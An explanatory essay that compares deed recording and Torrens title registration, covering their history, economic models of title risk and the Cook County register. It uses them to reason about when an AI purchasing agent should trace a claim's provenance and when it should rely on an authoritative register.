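# Authoritative registries or reconstructed provenance: what AI agents should rely on, judged by the history of land titles

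## Two ways to decide what to rely on, in land and on the web

Land buyers mostly rely on one of two systems to find out who owns a plot. In a recording system, a public office files deeds (the documents that transfer land) without judging them, and each buyer works out from the files who owns the land. In a registration system, also called a Torrens system after the South Australian politician Robert Richard Torrens, a public office checks each transfer and declares who owns the land, and its entry is conclusive with few exceptions. Most of the United States uses recording. Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia use Torrens registration, and England and Wales have a registration system of their own design.

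An AI agent, a program that carries out a task such as buying or booking with little supervision, faces the same problem as a land buyer whenever it acts on a claim from the web. It can trace the claim back to its origin and judge the sources and steps along the way, or it can look the matter up in an authoritative list. Some lists are guaranteed, meaning that the keeper accepts a defined liability to people who rely on a wrong entry. Land law has used both methods for more than a century, long enough for lawyers and economists to measure what each costs and see how each fails.

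### One order, two facts to settle

Suppose a building firm's AI purchasing agent is ordering 400 safety helmets from a supplier the firm has used twice before. An invoice arrives by email with a different bank account from the one on the earlier invoices. According to the supplier's product page, the helmet meets the safety standard the firm's sites require. Before it pays, the agent needs to know whether the new account belongs to the supplier and whether the helmet meets the standard.

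To trace the account, the agent starts from the invoice and works backwards. It compares the sender's address with the one in the signed contract, checks which account received the earlier payments, and looks for any notice of the change and how it arrived. It may ask a colleague to phone the supplier on the number in the contract, not the one on the invoice. For the helmet, it follows the product page to a test certificate, the certificate to a laboratory, and the laboratory to whoever accredited it, and checks that the certificate covers this model. In each case, the agent judges whether the claim is probably true. An agent at another firm buying from the same supplier, even on the same day, would have to repeat all of these checks.

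With registers, the agent needs only two queries. It sends the supplier's name and account number to a directory that the banks keep, which returns a match or a mismatch, and it looks up the model number in the standards body's list of certified products. The keepers of these registers have already judged the evidence once, on behalf of every firm that asks, but the agent can't see how they did it. Unless the keeper has promised to pay for errors, a wrong answer costs the firm as much as its own bad judgment would have.

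### Recording, from the deed to the policy

American deed recording goes back to the Massachusetts Bay Colony in the 1600s, and counties run most of it today. *Torrens and Recording* (McCormack, 1992) describes the system in full. A buyer hands a signed deed to the county recorder, who files a copy without ruling on whether the deed is valid. Filing does not make a void deed valid, and a deed can transfer ownership without being filed. Recording gives the buyer priority, and an owner who does not record may lose the land to a later buyer who does.

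The searcher next consults the deed indexes, which most counties arrange by surname, with one index for grantors, who gave land, and another for grantees, who received it. To check a seller called Smith, the searcher finds Smith in the grantee index, learns that she bought from Jones, looks up Jones as a grantee, and so on back in time. The searcher then works forward through the grantor index, checking each owner's name for anything that owner granted, such as a mortgage or an earlier sale of the same plot. The result is a chain of title, the sequence of transfers that links today's seller to an accepted first owner. A few states index by parcel instead, which makes searching much easier, but the recorder's staff then have to work out from each deed's legal description which parcel it concerns.

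Chains have gaps that the searcher has to judge. If a past transfer does not appear in the grantee index, McCormack notes, the searcher may have to guess how the land reached an owner before searching further back. Other defects do not show in the files. A signature may be forged, a neighbour may have acquired rights by long use, or a spouse may hold a share. In *Working title (insurance)*, the finance writer Patrick McKenzie imagines a case of the last kind, in which someone marries on a drunken impulse in another state, forgets about it, and later buys a house and sells it without the spouse's consent. Neither the buyer nor the next buyer gets good title, though no database open to them showed the marriage.

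McKenzie had just bought a duplex in Chicago. He points out that the county recorder there records only certain private transactions, not who owns a property, and that readers infer from them that somebody "very probably owns" it. His searcher had to read back 24 months, which covered two transactions.

Such a limited search makes sense only because someone takes on the remaining risk in the last step. Under the older practice, a lawyer reads an abstract (a summary of the recorded documents) and gives an opinion on the title. If the opinion is wrong, the client recovers only by proving that the lawyer or the abstractor was negligent, and the lawyer owes nothing for a defect outside the records. Title insurance, which was already displacing the lawyer's opinion when McCormack wrote, is a private policy that pays a buyer or lender if the reconstructed chain of title proves defective. The insurer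 searches, lists the defects it finds, and excludes them from the cover. It is liable for defects it missed, within the policy's limits, without proof of negligence. The usual policy also covers some defects that no search of the records would show.

### Registration, from the first examination to the fund

Torrens wanted to abolish the chain of title. Croucher (2008), in *Delenda Est Carthago!*, a lecture for the 150th anniversary of Torrens's reform, traces his campaign to two complaints. One was that title was derivative, so each owner's right was only as good as the rights of all the owners before. The other was that the same title had to be examined repeatedly. Sir Hugh Cairns, an English lawyer and politician who was pressing for a similar reform in London, described a man who spends up to three years and a good deal of money satisfying himself that he has bought a sound title. A year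 later he asks for a loan on the land, and the lender's lawyers insist on repeating the whole examination at his expense. Torrens compared such land to a gold ingot that has to be weighed again at every sale, losing a chip each time, whereas a coin with the Mint's stamp passes freely.

South Australia also had a local reason to act. The colony was about twenty years old, and speculators had traded its land constantly. The historian Douglas Pike, whom Croucher cites, thought the documents for three-quarters of its titles had probably been lost.

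South Australia's *Real Property Act* received assent in January 1858. Land that the Crown sold from July of that year came under the Act automatically. Older plots entered by first registration, the one-time examination that brings a parcel into a register, which was more thorough for more complicated titles. The owner handed in every deed, with an abstract and a declaration that the abstract was true. If the applicant had received the land directly from the Crown since October 1842 and nobody had dealt with it afterwards, the Registrar-General advertised the application in two successive weeks and waited two months. All other applications went to a board of three Lands Titles Commissioners, advised by two salaried lawyers. If the history was clear, the board set a wait of between one and twelve months. If it was unclear, the board could reject the application, or order notices as far away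 as London and a wait of up to three years. Anyone with a rival claim could lodge a caveat, a formal objection that halted the application but lapsed after three months unless the objector went to court.

In first registration, therefore, officials trace the title once so that buyers don't have to do it repeatedly. If no objection prevented it, the Registrar-General issued a certificate of title in two copies. The owner received one, and the other became a page in the register book, where the office recorded every mortgage and lease affecting the plot.

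From then on, seller and buyer signed a memorandum of sale, but under the Act no document transferred any interest in land until the Registrar-General had entered it in the register. South Australia's *Registrar-General's Report*, which Tasmania's parliament reprinted in 1861, describes the parties' own papers as "nothing more than authority for making that entry". On a sale of full ownership, the office cancelled the old certificate and made out a new one in the buyer's name. The report contrasts this with English title, quoting a witness to an official commission who said that "it can only be wrought out as an inference". A purchasing agent that has traced an invoice also has only an inference.

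Section 33 of the Act made every certificate and entry conclusive, except in cases of fraud or error. Lawyers call this protection indefeasibility, the rule that older, unregistered claims cannot defeat a registered owner's title. Croucher stresses that it was never absolute, and courts have disagreed ever since about whether a buyer who registers a forged transfer keeps the land.

A rule of this kind sometimes takes land from the person with the better claim, so the Act provided for compensation. Owners paid a farthing in the pound, about 0.1 per cent of the land's value, when they first brought land under the Act or inherited it. The money went into an assurance fund to compensate people who lost rights because of the register. A dispossessed owner first had to pursue whoever had gained the land by fraud, misrepresentation or error. If that failed, the fund paid the full amount a court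 had awarded, and the colony's general revenue covered any shortfall. Not every later system had such backing. In California, a single claim emptied the state's fund in 1937.

The Registrar-General reported that the first 1,500 or so estates had cost their owners about £3 each to register and had taken two months on average. Torrens himself held that post and was promoting the system, so his figures call for caution. They are also little guide to the price of first registration in a place with centuries of deeds, because no chain of title in the colony was much more than twenty years long.

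### Mirror, curtain and indemnity

A century after the Act, Ruoff (1957), an officer of the Land Registry in London, gave its ideas the names that lawyers still use. In *An Englishman Looks at the Torrens System*, he held that a system of registered title succeeds or fails by how closely it follows three principles. Under the mirror principle, the register reflects every fact that matters to the title. Under the curtain principle, a buyer need not look behind the register at the land's history. Under the insurance principle, also called the indemnity principle, anyone who suffers loss through an error in the register is entitled to compensation.

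Ruoff concluded from the third principle that a registry should work fast and accept a few mistakes, since the fund exists to repair them and elaborate precautions against every error cost the public more in total than the errors would. This reasoning bears on any register, of land or of bank accounts.

The mirror has attracted the most criticism. W. N. Harrison, reviewing Ruoff's book in the *Sydney Law Review*, argued that South Australia had compromised the mirror almost at once by adding to the unregistered interests that could bind an owner, and that the curtain was what really mattered. Zevenbergen, in *Overselling the Mirror and Curtain Principles of Land Titling*, doubts both. He writes that the mirror either leaves out a great deal or puts the title before reality, even when someone obtained the title by manipulation. Despite the curtain, buyers still ask for the earlier documents.

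In *What is the issue with land registration?*, surveying specialists Moss and Beck (2022) compare the two systems to a school sum. A register of deeds shows the working and leaves the reader to find the answer, while a register of title shows only the answer. They count the missing working as a loss because, when an entry is wrong, the deeds that would expose the mistake no longer decide who owns the land, and the rightful owner may have to accept money instead. McCormack also objects that registering title is less efficient. A registration office must examine every document as it arrives, while a title searcher examines documents only when somebody is about to rely on the result, and by then later events have often made some of them irrelevant.

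### Who settles the fact, and who bears the loss

Who settles a fact and who bears the loss when the answer is wrong are separate questions. Tracing and registration can each exist with or without protection against that loss. The answers to the two questions combine in six ways, and land law has an example of each.

| | No third party pays | A private insurer pays | A public fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
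| **Each user settles the fact by tracing** | Recording with only a lawyer's opinion, for defects outside the records | Recording with title insurance, the usual American arrangement | Recording with Iowa's state title guaranty |
| **A register settles the fact** | Malaysia's Torrens register | Title insurance on registered land in Minnesota, Canada and Australia, usually on top of a public fund | South Australia from 1858; England and Wales |

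A guarantee of title does not require an authoritative register, only someone with money who is willing to price the chance of error. Under the usual American arrangement, nobody in government certifies who owns a house in Chicago, but an insurer promises to pay the buyer if the title fails. The insurer bases that promise on a title search and an estimate of the odds of a defect.

A public guarantee does not require an authoritative registry either. Iowa kept its deeds, abstractors and lawyers, and added a state guaranty in 1985. Under the Iowa Code's *Iowa title guaranty program*, a state division guarantees a title only after a participating abstractor has updated the abstract and a participating lawyer has given an opinion on it. Claims are paid only from the title guaranty fund, and the state itself is not liable. The Iowa Code's *Legislative findings* (2026) describe the guaranty as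 an adjunct to the lawyers' system that also helps lenders sell their mortgages. Iowa Title Guaranty, which runs the program, calls it the only one of its kind in the country.

A register can also come without a guarantee. According to Halid and Hassim's *A comparative analysis of assurance fund vis-à-vis title insurance* (2021), Malaysia adopted the Torrens register but set up no state assurance fund, so an owner who loses land to a fraudster has to go to court with no certainty of recovering anything. In England and Wales, a register entry is enough to prove ownership and a state indemnity backs it, as the Law Commission's *Strengthening the foundations of land ownership* explains. Private insurers sell policies on registered land too. McCormack found title insurance in common use for Torrens property around Minneapolis, and Halid and Hassim report a steady trade in Canada and the arrival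 of American insurers in Australia. In these places the policy mostly adds to the public fund by covering risks that the fund leaves out, so the middle cell of the table's lower row has no pure example.

The guarantees also pay different people. A title insurer pays the buyer who relied on a bad title, while a Torrens fund mainly pays the owner who lost the land, because the buyer who relied on the register usually keeps it.

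This also matters outside land. Suppose the agent in the helmet order pays a thief's account. If an insurer backs the agent, the firm still owes the supplier and claims its loss on the policy. Under a Torrens rule for bank accounts, payment to the listed account would settle the debt, and the unpaid supplier would claim on the fund. Either would work for the payment, but only insurance would work for the helmet's strength, since no legal rule can make weak plastic strong. The nearest thing in Ruoff's book to a guarantee for an agent is his proposal that the titles office answer a buyer's enquiry with an official search, and compensate the buyer from the fund if its staff made a mistake.

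### What provenance can and cannot establish

The web counterpart of a chain of title is a claim's provenance, the record of where the claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Molyneux, who writes about AI for English property lawyers and sells them a data platform, divides provenance into parts that an agent could check. Lineage is the origin of each piece of data: an official register, a seller's form, or the output of an AI model. Reasoning is the path from the data to the conclusion. Completeness covers what evidence was missing and whether the conclusion allows for it. As an example of a well-sourced output, he gives a lease of 125 years from 1969 with 68 years left, below the 80 that most lenders want. The output includes the name of the official register that supplied the dates and the day they were retrieved.

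His example also shows that the two methods mix, because the trail is sound largely because it ends at a register. An agent tracing the helmet certificate would ideally also end at the accreditation body's own list, where it would rely on the list's keeper for the last step.

Even a complete trail establishes only who made a claim and how it travelled. The laboratory may have tested a genuine sample and issued a genuine certificate, which the supplier posted unaltered, while the factory has since switched to a cheaper plastic. The email with the new account number may have come from the supplier's mail server because a thief had the password. Land recording systems have the same weakness, since a clerk can copy, file and index a forged deed correctly and the deed still passes nothing to the buyer. A careful trace therefore lowers title risk but does not eliminate it. In land, title risk is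 the probability that a valid rival claim will defeat the right a holder thought they had, and for a web claim it is the probability that the claim is false.

A broken trail does not prove that a claim is false. Many South Australian owners in the 1850s had lost deeds or had papers with technical faults, and could not easily sell. When officials examined such titles, South Australia's Registrar-General reported, they found far fewer truly bad ones than most people had supposed. The great majority of owners with doubtful titles did own their land but could not prove it to a buyer's lawyer.

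## What economic models say about tracing and registering

When two people have valid claims to the same plot, only one can have the land, and the other gets money or nothing. Economists who compare recording with registration start with who gets what, because that determines how much a buyer could lose and therefore how much is worth spending on checks.

### Land for one claimant, money for the other

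*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the terms that economists use. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the right without the holder's agreement by paying a value set by a court or another public body. One house can have both kinds of protection, since its owner can refuse a neighbour's offer but not a compulsory purchase by the government.

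A liability rule is most useful where bargaining would fail. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants a park on land belonging to 1,000 owners. Its 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, and the owners would each accept $8,000, or $8 million in total. Everybody could gain, but some owners may hold out for more of the $2 million difference and prevent the sale. Setting the price by public valuation avoids this problem, but owners then receive only the market price, and an owner who is attached to a plot may value it at much more.

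If a forger sells an owner's land, recording lets her reclaim it from the buyer (a property rule), while registration usually leaves her with only compensation (a liability rule). The buyer could not have bargained with her, because he did not know she existed. According to Arruñada's *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent*, registration can work this way because the registrar refuses a transfer until everyone whose rights it affects has consented. The liability rule then applies only to the few people this check misses.

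### What title risk does to the price of land

*A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008) models how each rule affects the value of a property with a building on it. Let R be the present value of the property's future income, meaning what that income is worth as a sum today. Let T be the present value of the costs of future transfers, I the value of the building and other improvements, and p the title risk. The owner also pays for protection against rival claims, through an insurance premium under recording or a registration fee under Torrens. The model assumes that both charges are actuarially fair, so each equals the probability of a loss times its size. The property is then worth R − T, less the cost of protection.

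Under recording, a successful claimant takes the property but has to pay the owner for the improvements. The owner therefore loses R − T − I, and the fair premium is p times that amount:

Value under recording = R − T − p × (R − T − I)

Under registration, the owner keeps the property and the fund pays the claimant the value of the bare land. The fair fee is p times the land value. But the fee itself lowers the land value, since a buyer of the land takes it into account. If L is the land value, then L = R − I − T − pL, which gives L = (R − I − T)/(1 + p). Adding the improvements back gives the value of the whole property:

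Value under registration = I + (R − I − T)/(1 + p)

If transfers cost the same under both systems, subtracting one value from the other leaves a simple gap:

Registration's advantage = p²/(1 + p) × (R − I − T)

Land is worth more under registration than under recording whenever it is worth anything, but usually by very little. At a title risk of 10 per cent, a property with R = 100, I = 50 and T = 0 is worth 95 under recording and 95.45 under registration. At a risk of 1 per cent, the values are 99.50 and 99.505, a gap of about 0.005. Because the risk is squared in the formula for the gap, a risk ten times smaller makes the gap roughly a hundred times smaller.

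Miceli and colleagues compare title risk under recording to an income tax on the land's earnings, and title risk under registration to a property tax on its value, which costs less at the same rate. In the example with a 10 per cent risk, the recorded owner pays a premium of 10 per cent of 50, which is 5. The registered owner pays 10 per cent of 45.45, about 4.55, because the fund compensates claimants at a land price that title risk has already lowered. Registration's whole advantage is this difference in charges.

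The gain to people on the register equals what claimants lose on average. A valid claimant nets 50 under recording (a property worth 100, less 50 for the building) and 45.45 under registration. With equal transfer costs, registration in this model therefore creates no wealth but shifts a little from people with old claims to people on the register.

### How a small transfer cost reverses the result

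Transfers do not cost the same in practice. Under registration, an official has to approve each one, and Miceli and colleagues expect this to make registered transfers dearer. Setting the two values equal, with a separate transfer cost for each system, gives the title risk at which an owner would be indifferent between them:

Crossover risk = √[(T under registration − T under recording) / (R − I − T under recording)]

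Recording gives the higher value below this risk and registration above it. In the example, if recorded transfers cost nothing and registered ones cost 0.5, the two systems give equal value at a risk of 10 per cent. Few owners face a risk that high. At a risk of 1 per cent, an extra cost of 0.005 is enough to cancel registration's advantage. For a property with a return of $1 million, half of it in the building, that extra cost is $50 over all future transfers.

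At zero risk nobody would pay extra to register, and at very high risk almost everybody would. The models therefore predict that owners who can choose will register doubtful titles and leave clean ones out. Sale prices from Cook County, Illinois, only partly support this prediction.

For an agent, a routine payment to a familiar account is like a clean title. If the account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, tracing is the better choice in the model once a guaranteed register costs even slightly more. This holds only if the register prevents no errors that tracing would miss, one of the assumptions that economists dispute.

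### File nothing, record or register

Owners can also neither trace nor register their title. A family may hold land for decades with only an unfiled deed and its own presence there to support its claim. Arruñada and Garoupa (2004), in *The Choice of Titling System in Land*, include this option, which they call privacy, and assume that the more a system costs, the less risk it leaves. They express the risk as a loss rate, the share of the land's value that the owner can expect to lose. The rate covers the chance of losing the land, as well as the extra costs and lost sales caused by doubt about the title.

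Let the loss rate be d₀ with no filing, d₁ with recording and d₂ with registration, and let recording cost a and registration cost b. Each option is then worth the land value, less the expected loss, less the cost. An owner gains by recording if the reduction in expected loss exceeds the cost of recording, and by registering if the further reduction exceeds the further cost. This gives two thresholds:

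Recording pays above a land value of a/(d₀ − d₁)

Registration pays above a land value of (b − a)/(d₁ − d₂)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss rate is 10 per cent for an owner who does nothing, 3 per cent with recording and 0.5 per cent with registration, and that recording costs 10 and registration 60. Recording is then better than doing nothing for land worth more than 10/0.07, or about 143, and registration is better than recording for land worth more than 50/0.025, or 2,000. An owner with land worth 1,000 keeps 960 on average after recording, 935 after registering and 900 after doing nothing. For land worth 3,000, the figures are 2,900, 2,925 and 2,700.

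If the cost of recording falls from 10 to 1, as the cost of a trace may when an AI agent does the work, the lower threshold drops from 143 to about 14 and the upper one rises from 2,000 to 2,360. The lower cost therefore matters most between the new and old lower thresholds, where people previously checked nothing. It takes only a few cases away from the register, and even free tracing would raise the upper threshold only to 2,400.

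Better accuracy raises the upper threshold much further. If tracing still costs 1 but its loss rate falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, registration is worthwhile only for sums above 11,800. For large sums, if agents caught false claims more often, that would do more to displace registers than any further fall in the price of tracing.

### The same variables in an agent's decision

| In the land models | In an agent's decision |
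|---|---|
| Title risk (p) | Chance that the claim is false |
| Return on the property (R) | What the order is worth to the firm if the claim is true |
| Improvements (I) | What the firm recovers if the claim is false, such as a refund or a recalled payment |
| Transfer cost (T) | Cost and delay of checking, order after order |
| Land value in the thresholds | Amount at stake if the agent acts on a false claim |
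| Loss rate with no filing (d₀) | Expected loss, as a share of the stake, if the agent acts unchecked |
| Loss rate with recording (d₁) | The same after a trace |
| Loss rate with registration (d₂) | The same after a register lookup |
| Recording cost (a) | Cost of one trace |
| Registration cost (b) | Cost of a lookup, plus the firm's share of getting the fact into the register and backing the guarantee |

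Suppose the 400 helmets cost 20 each, for an invoice of 8,000. With the original figures, paying the new account unchecked costs the firm 800 on average, tracing it costs 250 (an expected loss of 240 plus a fee of 10), and using the register costs 100, so the agent should use the register. If the firm were buying a sample box for 100, the agent should pay without checking, because the expected loss of 10 is less than the 13 that a trace and its remaining risk would cost.

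The register's assumed cost of 60 is far more than the cost of a single query to an existing directory, which is close to zero. Arruñada and Garoupa note that if registration is cheap enough relative to recording, recording is never the best choice. With these loss rates and a trace cost of 10, this holds when the register costs less than about 13.6. An agent that can query a reliable register almost for free should therefore not trace facts that the register covers.

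Most of the cost is in first registration. If properly verifying a supplier's account cost 6,000, each firm's share would be 60 if 100 firms ever paid that supplier, and 0.60 if 10,000 did. A fact that only one buyer will ever need is rarely worth registering, so that buyer's agent has to trace it or take the risk that it is wrong.

### What happens when only one system is on offer

A state usually offers either recording or registration, and owners who dislike it can still file nothing. With the figures above and no recording office, registration is worth its cost for land valued above 60/0.095, or about 632. The table compares the option owners would choose with the best of the three.

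| Land value | Best choice | If only recording is on offer | If only registration is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 143 | File nothing | File nothing | File nothing |
| 143 to 632 | Record | Record | File nothing |
| 632 to 2,000 | Record | Record | Register |
| Over 2,000 | Register | Record | Register |

In the second row, owners who would have recorded their deeds find registration too expensive and end up with no public protection. Arruñada and Garoupa call this crowding out. In the third row, owners buy more security than their land justifies (over-assurance). In the last row, a recording system leaves valuable land with too much risk (under-assurance).

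The better system depends on how many plots fall into each group. If registration replaces recording, a plot worth 400 loses 18, a plot worth 1,000 loses 25, and a plot worth 5,000 gains 75. A district with one plot of each gains 32 from registration. With two more plots worth 400, it loses 4. When land prices rise, more plots move into the top group, and Arruñada and Garoupa suggest that this may be why England, Scotland and parts of Canada moved towards registration.

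Both systems can reduce the damage. Under recording, an owner of valuable land can pay for a deeper title search or go to court to settle the title permanently. In the extended model, owners buy more effort when the land is worth more, much as a sensible agent would phone the supplier about an invoice for 8,000 but not about one for 50. Registers often accept cheaper provisional entries with weaker legal effect. A register of facts could likewise list claims it has received but not yet verified, provided that agents can tell them apart from verified ones.

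Owners also tend to buy more protection than is best for society. When a rightful claimant takes land, the current owner's loss is the claimant's gain, so society loses only through the dispute and the sales that doubt prevents. In the model, if society's loss is half the owner's, the best price for filing is twice what filing costs to provide. By contrast, an agent checking the helmets will check too little if it counts only the firm's losses, because nobody gains when a helmet shatters and the worker wearing it suffers harm that the firm's accounts may not fully show.

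### Honest sellers who cannot prove it

Doubt about titles also keeps land with sound titles off the market. Arruñada and Garoupa consider a seller who knows how good the title is and a buyer who knows only the range of possible risks. The buyer offers a price based on the average risk among owners who would accept it. Owners with the soundest titles find the offer too low and keep their land, which raises the average risk among the remaining sellers and lowers the offer further.

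Suppose a plot with a perfect title is worth 100 to its owner and 104 to a buyer. If the title risk could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, the formula gives a price of about 86.7, and only the third of owners with the worst titles sell. If a better system cuts the maximum risk to 10 per cent, the price rises to 97.5 and three-quarters of owners sell.

The South Australians who owned their land but could not prove it faced this kind of discount. An honest small supplier would face it too if agents discounted every certificate they could not verify by the average rate of fraud. A count of bad purchases would not include these losses, because they come from good deals that nobody made.

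### Why a guarantee needs errors to be rare

A recording office can keep operating with many bad titles, but a guaranteed register has to pay for its mistakes. South Australia's fee of about 0.1 per cent of land value would cover one total loss for every thousand plots of equal value. If owners lost one plot in 200, the 0.5 per cent loss rate in the example, the fund would owe five times what it had collected.

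Arruñada and Garoupa therefore think a register should use a liability rule only if its error rate is very low. Frequent errors bankrupt the register and lead the state to abolish it. According to Arruñada and Garoupa, this happened to Torrens registers in many American states. Raising the fee may not help, because owners with good titles gain least from registering and are the first to stay away. Arruñada expects this problem to grow as owners get more freedom to choose between systems, because the register then attracts the worst titles and its fund pays more claims.

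Miceli and Kieyah (2002), in *The Economics of Land Title Reform*, show that a register can also fail because too few people join, even if everyone would be better off inside it. Registers have high fixed costs, so the cost per plot falls as more owners join. Suppose a district has 100 plots, each worth 100 with a clean title. Because the titles are doubtful, the plots' current values are spread evenly between 60 and 85. The register costs 1,000 to run, plus 2 per plot. If everyone joins, each owner pays 12 and is left with 88, which is more than any plot is worth today.

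If only 30 owners join, however, each pays about 35 and ends up with about 65. Only 19 owners would accept that, so the cost per plot rises again and the register empties. If 40 join, each pays 27, which 52 owners would accept, and membership grows until every owner has joined. The tipping point is about 34 plots.

Even if a government charged 12 from the start and covered the early losses, an owner whose title is already good enough to make the plot worth 90 would not register, although adding that plot would cost the register only 2. Miceli and Kieyah conclude that a new register may have to be compulsory, and they credit compulsion with the success of registration in England. A directory of suppliers' bank accounts would face the same difficulty, because agents have little reason to query it until most suppliers are listed.

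### The assumptions behind the results

In the model of Miceli and colleagues, the gap between the systems is so small because title insurance is fairly priced. *Title Insurance Protecting Property at What Price* (2022), a law review article, cites evidence that American title insurance is priced above its total cost of production. Even a modest overcharge can outweigh the effect of the legal rule. In the example with a 1 per cent risk, a premium 20 per cent above the fair price lowers the recorded property's value from 99.50 to 99.40. Registration's advantage grows about twentyfold, from 0.005 to about 0.105, even though the risk and the law are unchanged.

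The article also describes title insurance as a way to eliminate risks before a policy starts, more than a way to spread them. Much of a premium therefore pays for searching, which belongs with the transfer costs in the model. An agent's operator should separate the part of a guarantee's price that covers checking from the part that covers the remaining risk.

The assumption of equal risk matters even more. Miceli and colleagues give a property the same title risk under both systems, so in their model registration changes who bears a loss but doesn't prevent any. Arruñada and Garoupa object that registration exists largely to prevent losses, because officials clear up conflicting claims before a transfer takes effect. In the first model, with R = 100, I = 50 and T = 0, registration has an advantage of about 0.04 when the risk is 3 per cent under both systems. The advantage rises to 1.25 if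 registration cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent. An agent's operator should therefore find out how often the register is wrong compared with a careful trace before looking at the terms of the guarantee.

Arruñada and Garoupa also reject the assumption that the current owner values the land more than the claimant does. In their account, the case for registration in earlier papers by Miceli and various co-authors depends on it. If the two sides can bargain easily after a dispute, the land ends up with whoever values it most under either system. If they cannot, registration is better because it leaves the land with the owner, who values it more. But the claimant may be more attached to the land, as when a forger has dispossessed a family. Arruñada and Garoupa instead count the cost to society of involuntary transfers, whether those transfers favour the owner or the claimant.

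Their complaint that these earlier models ignored differences in cost applies less to the 2008 paper, which allows transfer costs to differ but still leaves out owners who file nothing. A weak point of their own model is its assumption that registration costs more and protects better than recording. Arruñada questions both parts. The cost of repeated title searches and of private companies' duplicate copies of the public records may cancel out recording's apparent saving. A slow register works as little more than a file of deeds for transfers still awaiting approval, and courts sometimes enforce rights that do not appear in the register.

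For these reasons, Arruñada and Garoupa argue that theory alone cannot decide between the systems and that the choice depends on measured costs and loss rates. They compare well-run versions of both and concede that a dysfunctional register performs worse than good recording with private title assurance.

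## Two title systems in one place

Arruñada and Garoupa want the choice between the systems to rest on measured costs and loss rates. The closest comparisons come from places that ran both systems at once. Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, did so for most of the twentieth century, and Hawaii began doing so in 1903. Owners there could register their land or leave it in the recording system, so economists could compare prices, and officials could compare costs, under the same courts and in the same property market.

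### Cook County's register, from 1897 to 1996

The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed the county's land records, so buyers could no longer trace most chains of title to before 1871. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Torrens Title* presents the Torrens system as the legislature's answer to this gap, though it came a quarter century later. According to McCormack, voters approved a first Torrens law in 1895, a court struck it down in 1896, a second law followed in 1897, and the Torrens office opened in March 1899.

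Property businesses used the register heavily while the city was expanding. By 1937 it held about 20 per cent of the county's 1.3 million parcels. After that it almost stopped growing. The Encyclopedia of Chicago counts only 163 new registrations from 1967 to 1977, and McCormack reports none after 1981.

By the 1930s, title insurers had sixty years of new records to search, which made recorded titles much easier to insure. In the late 1970s, lenders began to sell their mortgages to distant investors, who would not accept a Torrens certificate as a guarantee of title. By 1989, buyers or lenders were taking out title insurance in about 95 per cent of transfers of registered land.

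The Encyclopedia of Chicago adds that lawyers preferred the insurers because they were faster. Its entry cites an article by Guerino Turano, a former general counsel of the register's main competitor, Chicago Title Insurance, according to an obituary (Illinois State Bar Association, *Guerino Turano 1929-2015*, 2015). But McCormack, a law professor in Chicago, also found the register slow to use. Buyers and sellers had to complete a sale inside the Torrens office, and members of the public had to book at least a month ahead. The registrar had deputised title insurers' employees, who handled half of the transfers. The office still expected to lose $545,000 in 1989. Carol Moseley Braun, the official in charge of both systems, then led the campaign to abolish the register.

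Sources date the end of the register to 1992 or 1996. Both dates have a basis because the legislature closed the register in stages. The repeal law took effect on 1 January 1992. From that day, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, no more land could be registered. When an owner next sold or mortgaged a registered parcel, the registrar refused to register the new document and sent the current certificate of title to the recorder instead. According to LegalFix's *Torrens Repeal Law*, a copy of the whole statute, the certificate then became the start of a new chain of title, free of nearly all older claims. On 1 January 1997, or as soon afterwards as was practicable, the registrar had to move every remaining parcel in the same way, so 1996 was the register's last full year.

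People with claims from the Torrens years could still apply to the compensation fund. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 097-0118* moved the original Torrens Act's expiry from 2037 to 1 January 2014.

### What the sale prices show

Miceli and colleagues used Cook County to test their prediction that owners register doubtful titles and leave clean ones in the recording system. Their 2008 study covers 2,363 sales of commercial and industrial buildings in 1986–87 and 1990–91, of which 206 involved registered property. Comparing average prices alone would have been misleading because the registered buildings were smaller, newer and farther from the city centre, at an average of 14 miles against 10 for the others. Owners may also have registered for reasons that affect the price but that sales data don't show, such as a known flaw in the title.

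The researchers corrected for this in two steps. They first estimated the probability that each property was registered from its location, lot size, building size and age, the period of the sale, and whether more than five registered properties had sold within a mile. They then regressed the log price on the property's features, this probability, and a correction term for unmeasured reasons behind the owner's choice. The coefficient on the probability estimates how much the log price changes when a property goes from recorded to registered.

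| | Commercial | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | about 1,645 | about 718 |
| Sales of registered property | about 141 | about 65 |
| Coefficient on the probability of registration | 2.12 | −2.37 |
| Where registered buildings would sell for more, by the model | Registration | Registration |
| Where recorded buildings would sell for more, by the model | Registration | Recording |

The last two rows depend on the correction term as well as the coefficient, so registered industrial buildings can gain from registration even though the coefficient is negative. The industrial results fit the theory, since each group of owners was in the system that suited its property. The commercial results fit it only for registered buildings. Recorded commercial buildings would also have sold for more if registered, which Miceli and colleagues call puzzling because it implies that their owners passed up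 a gain.

The size of the coefficients is a reason to doubt the puzzle. Read literally, a coefficient of 2.12 on the log price means registration multiplied the price of a commercial building by 8.3, and −2.37 means it cut the price of an industrial building by 91 per cent. On that reading, the owner of a recorded shop worth $1 million could have raised its value to more than $8 million with one court application, yet almost nobody applied.

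These figures describe a change in the modelled probability from 0 to 1, which the data hardly contain. The probability averaged 0.08 for recorded properties and 0.18 for registered ones, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the sales used to fit it. Within that narrow range, the correction term also moves with the probability, so their effects are hard to separate. In both samples the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. The coefficients may indicate the direction of a price difference, but they cannot establish its size.

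The model also assumes that sellers were still choosing whether to register, which the county's history contradicts. Sales in 1990–91 were more likely to involve registered property, and Miceli and colleagues infer that owners were more inclined to register as repeal approached. But if nobody had added land to the register since 1981, the later sales must have included more parcels that earlier owners had registered.

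The strongest predictor, having registered neighbours, has a similar weakness. The researchers take it as a sign of neighbourhood-wide title problems, but a developer who registered one large tract before dividing it would have produced the same cluster of registered parcels. The data don't measure title risk directly.

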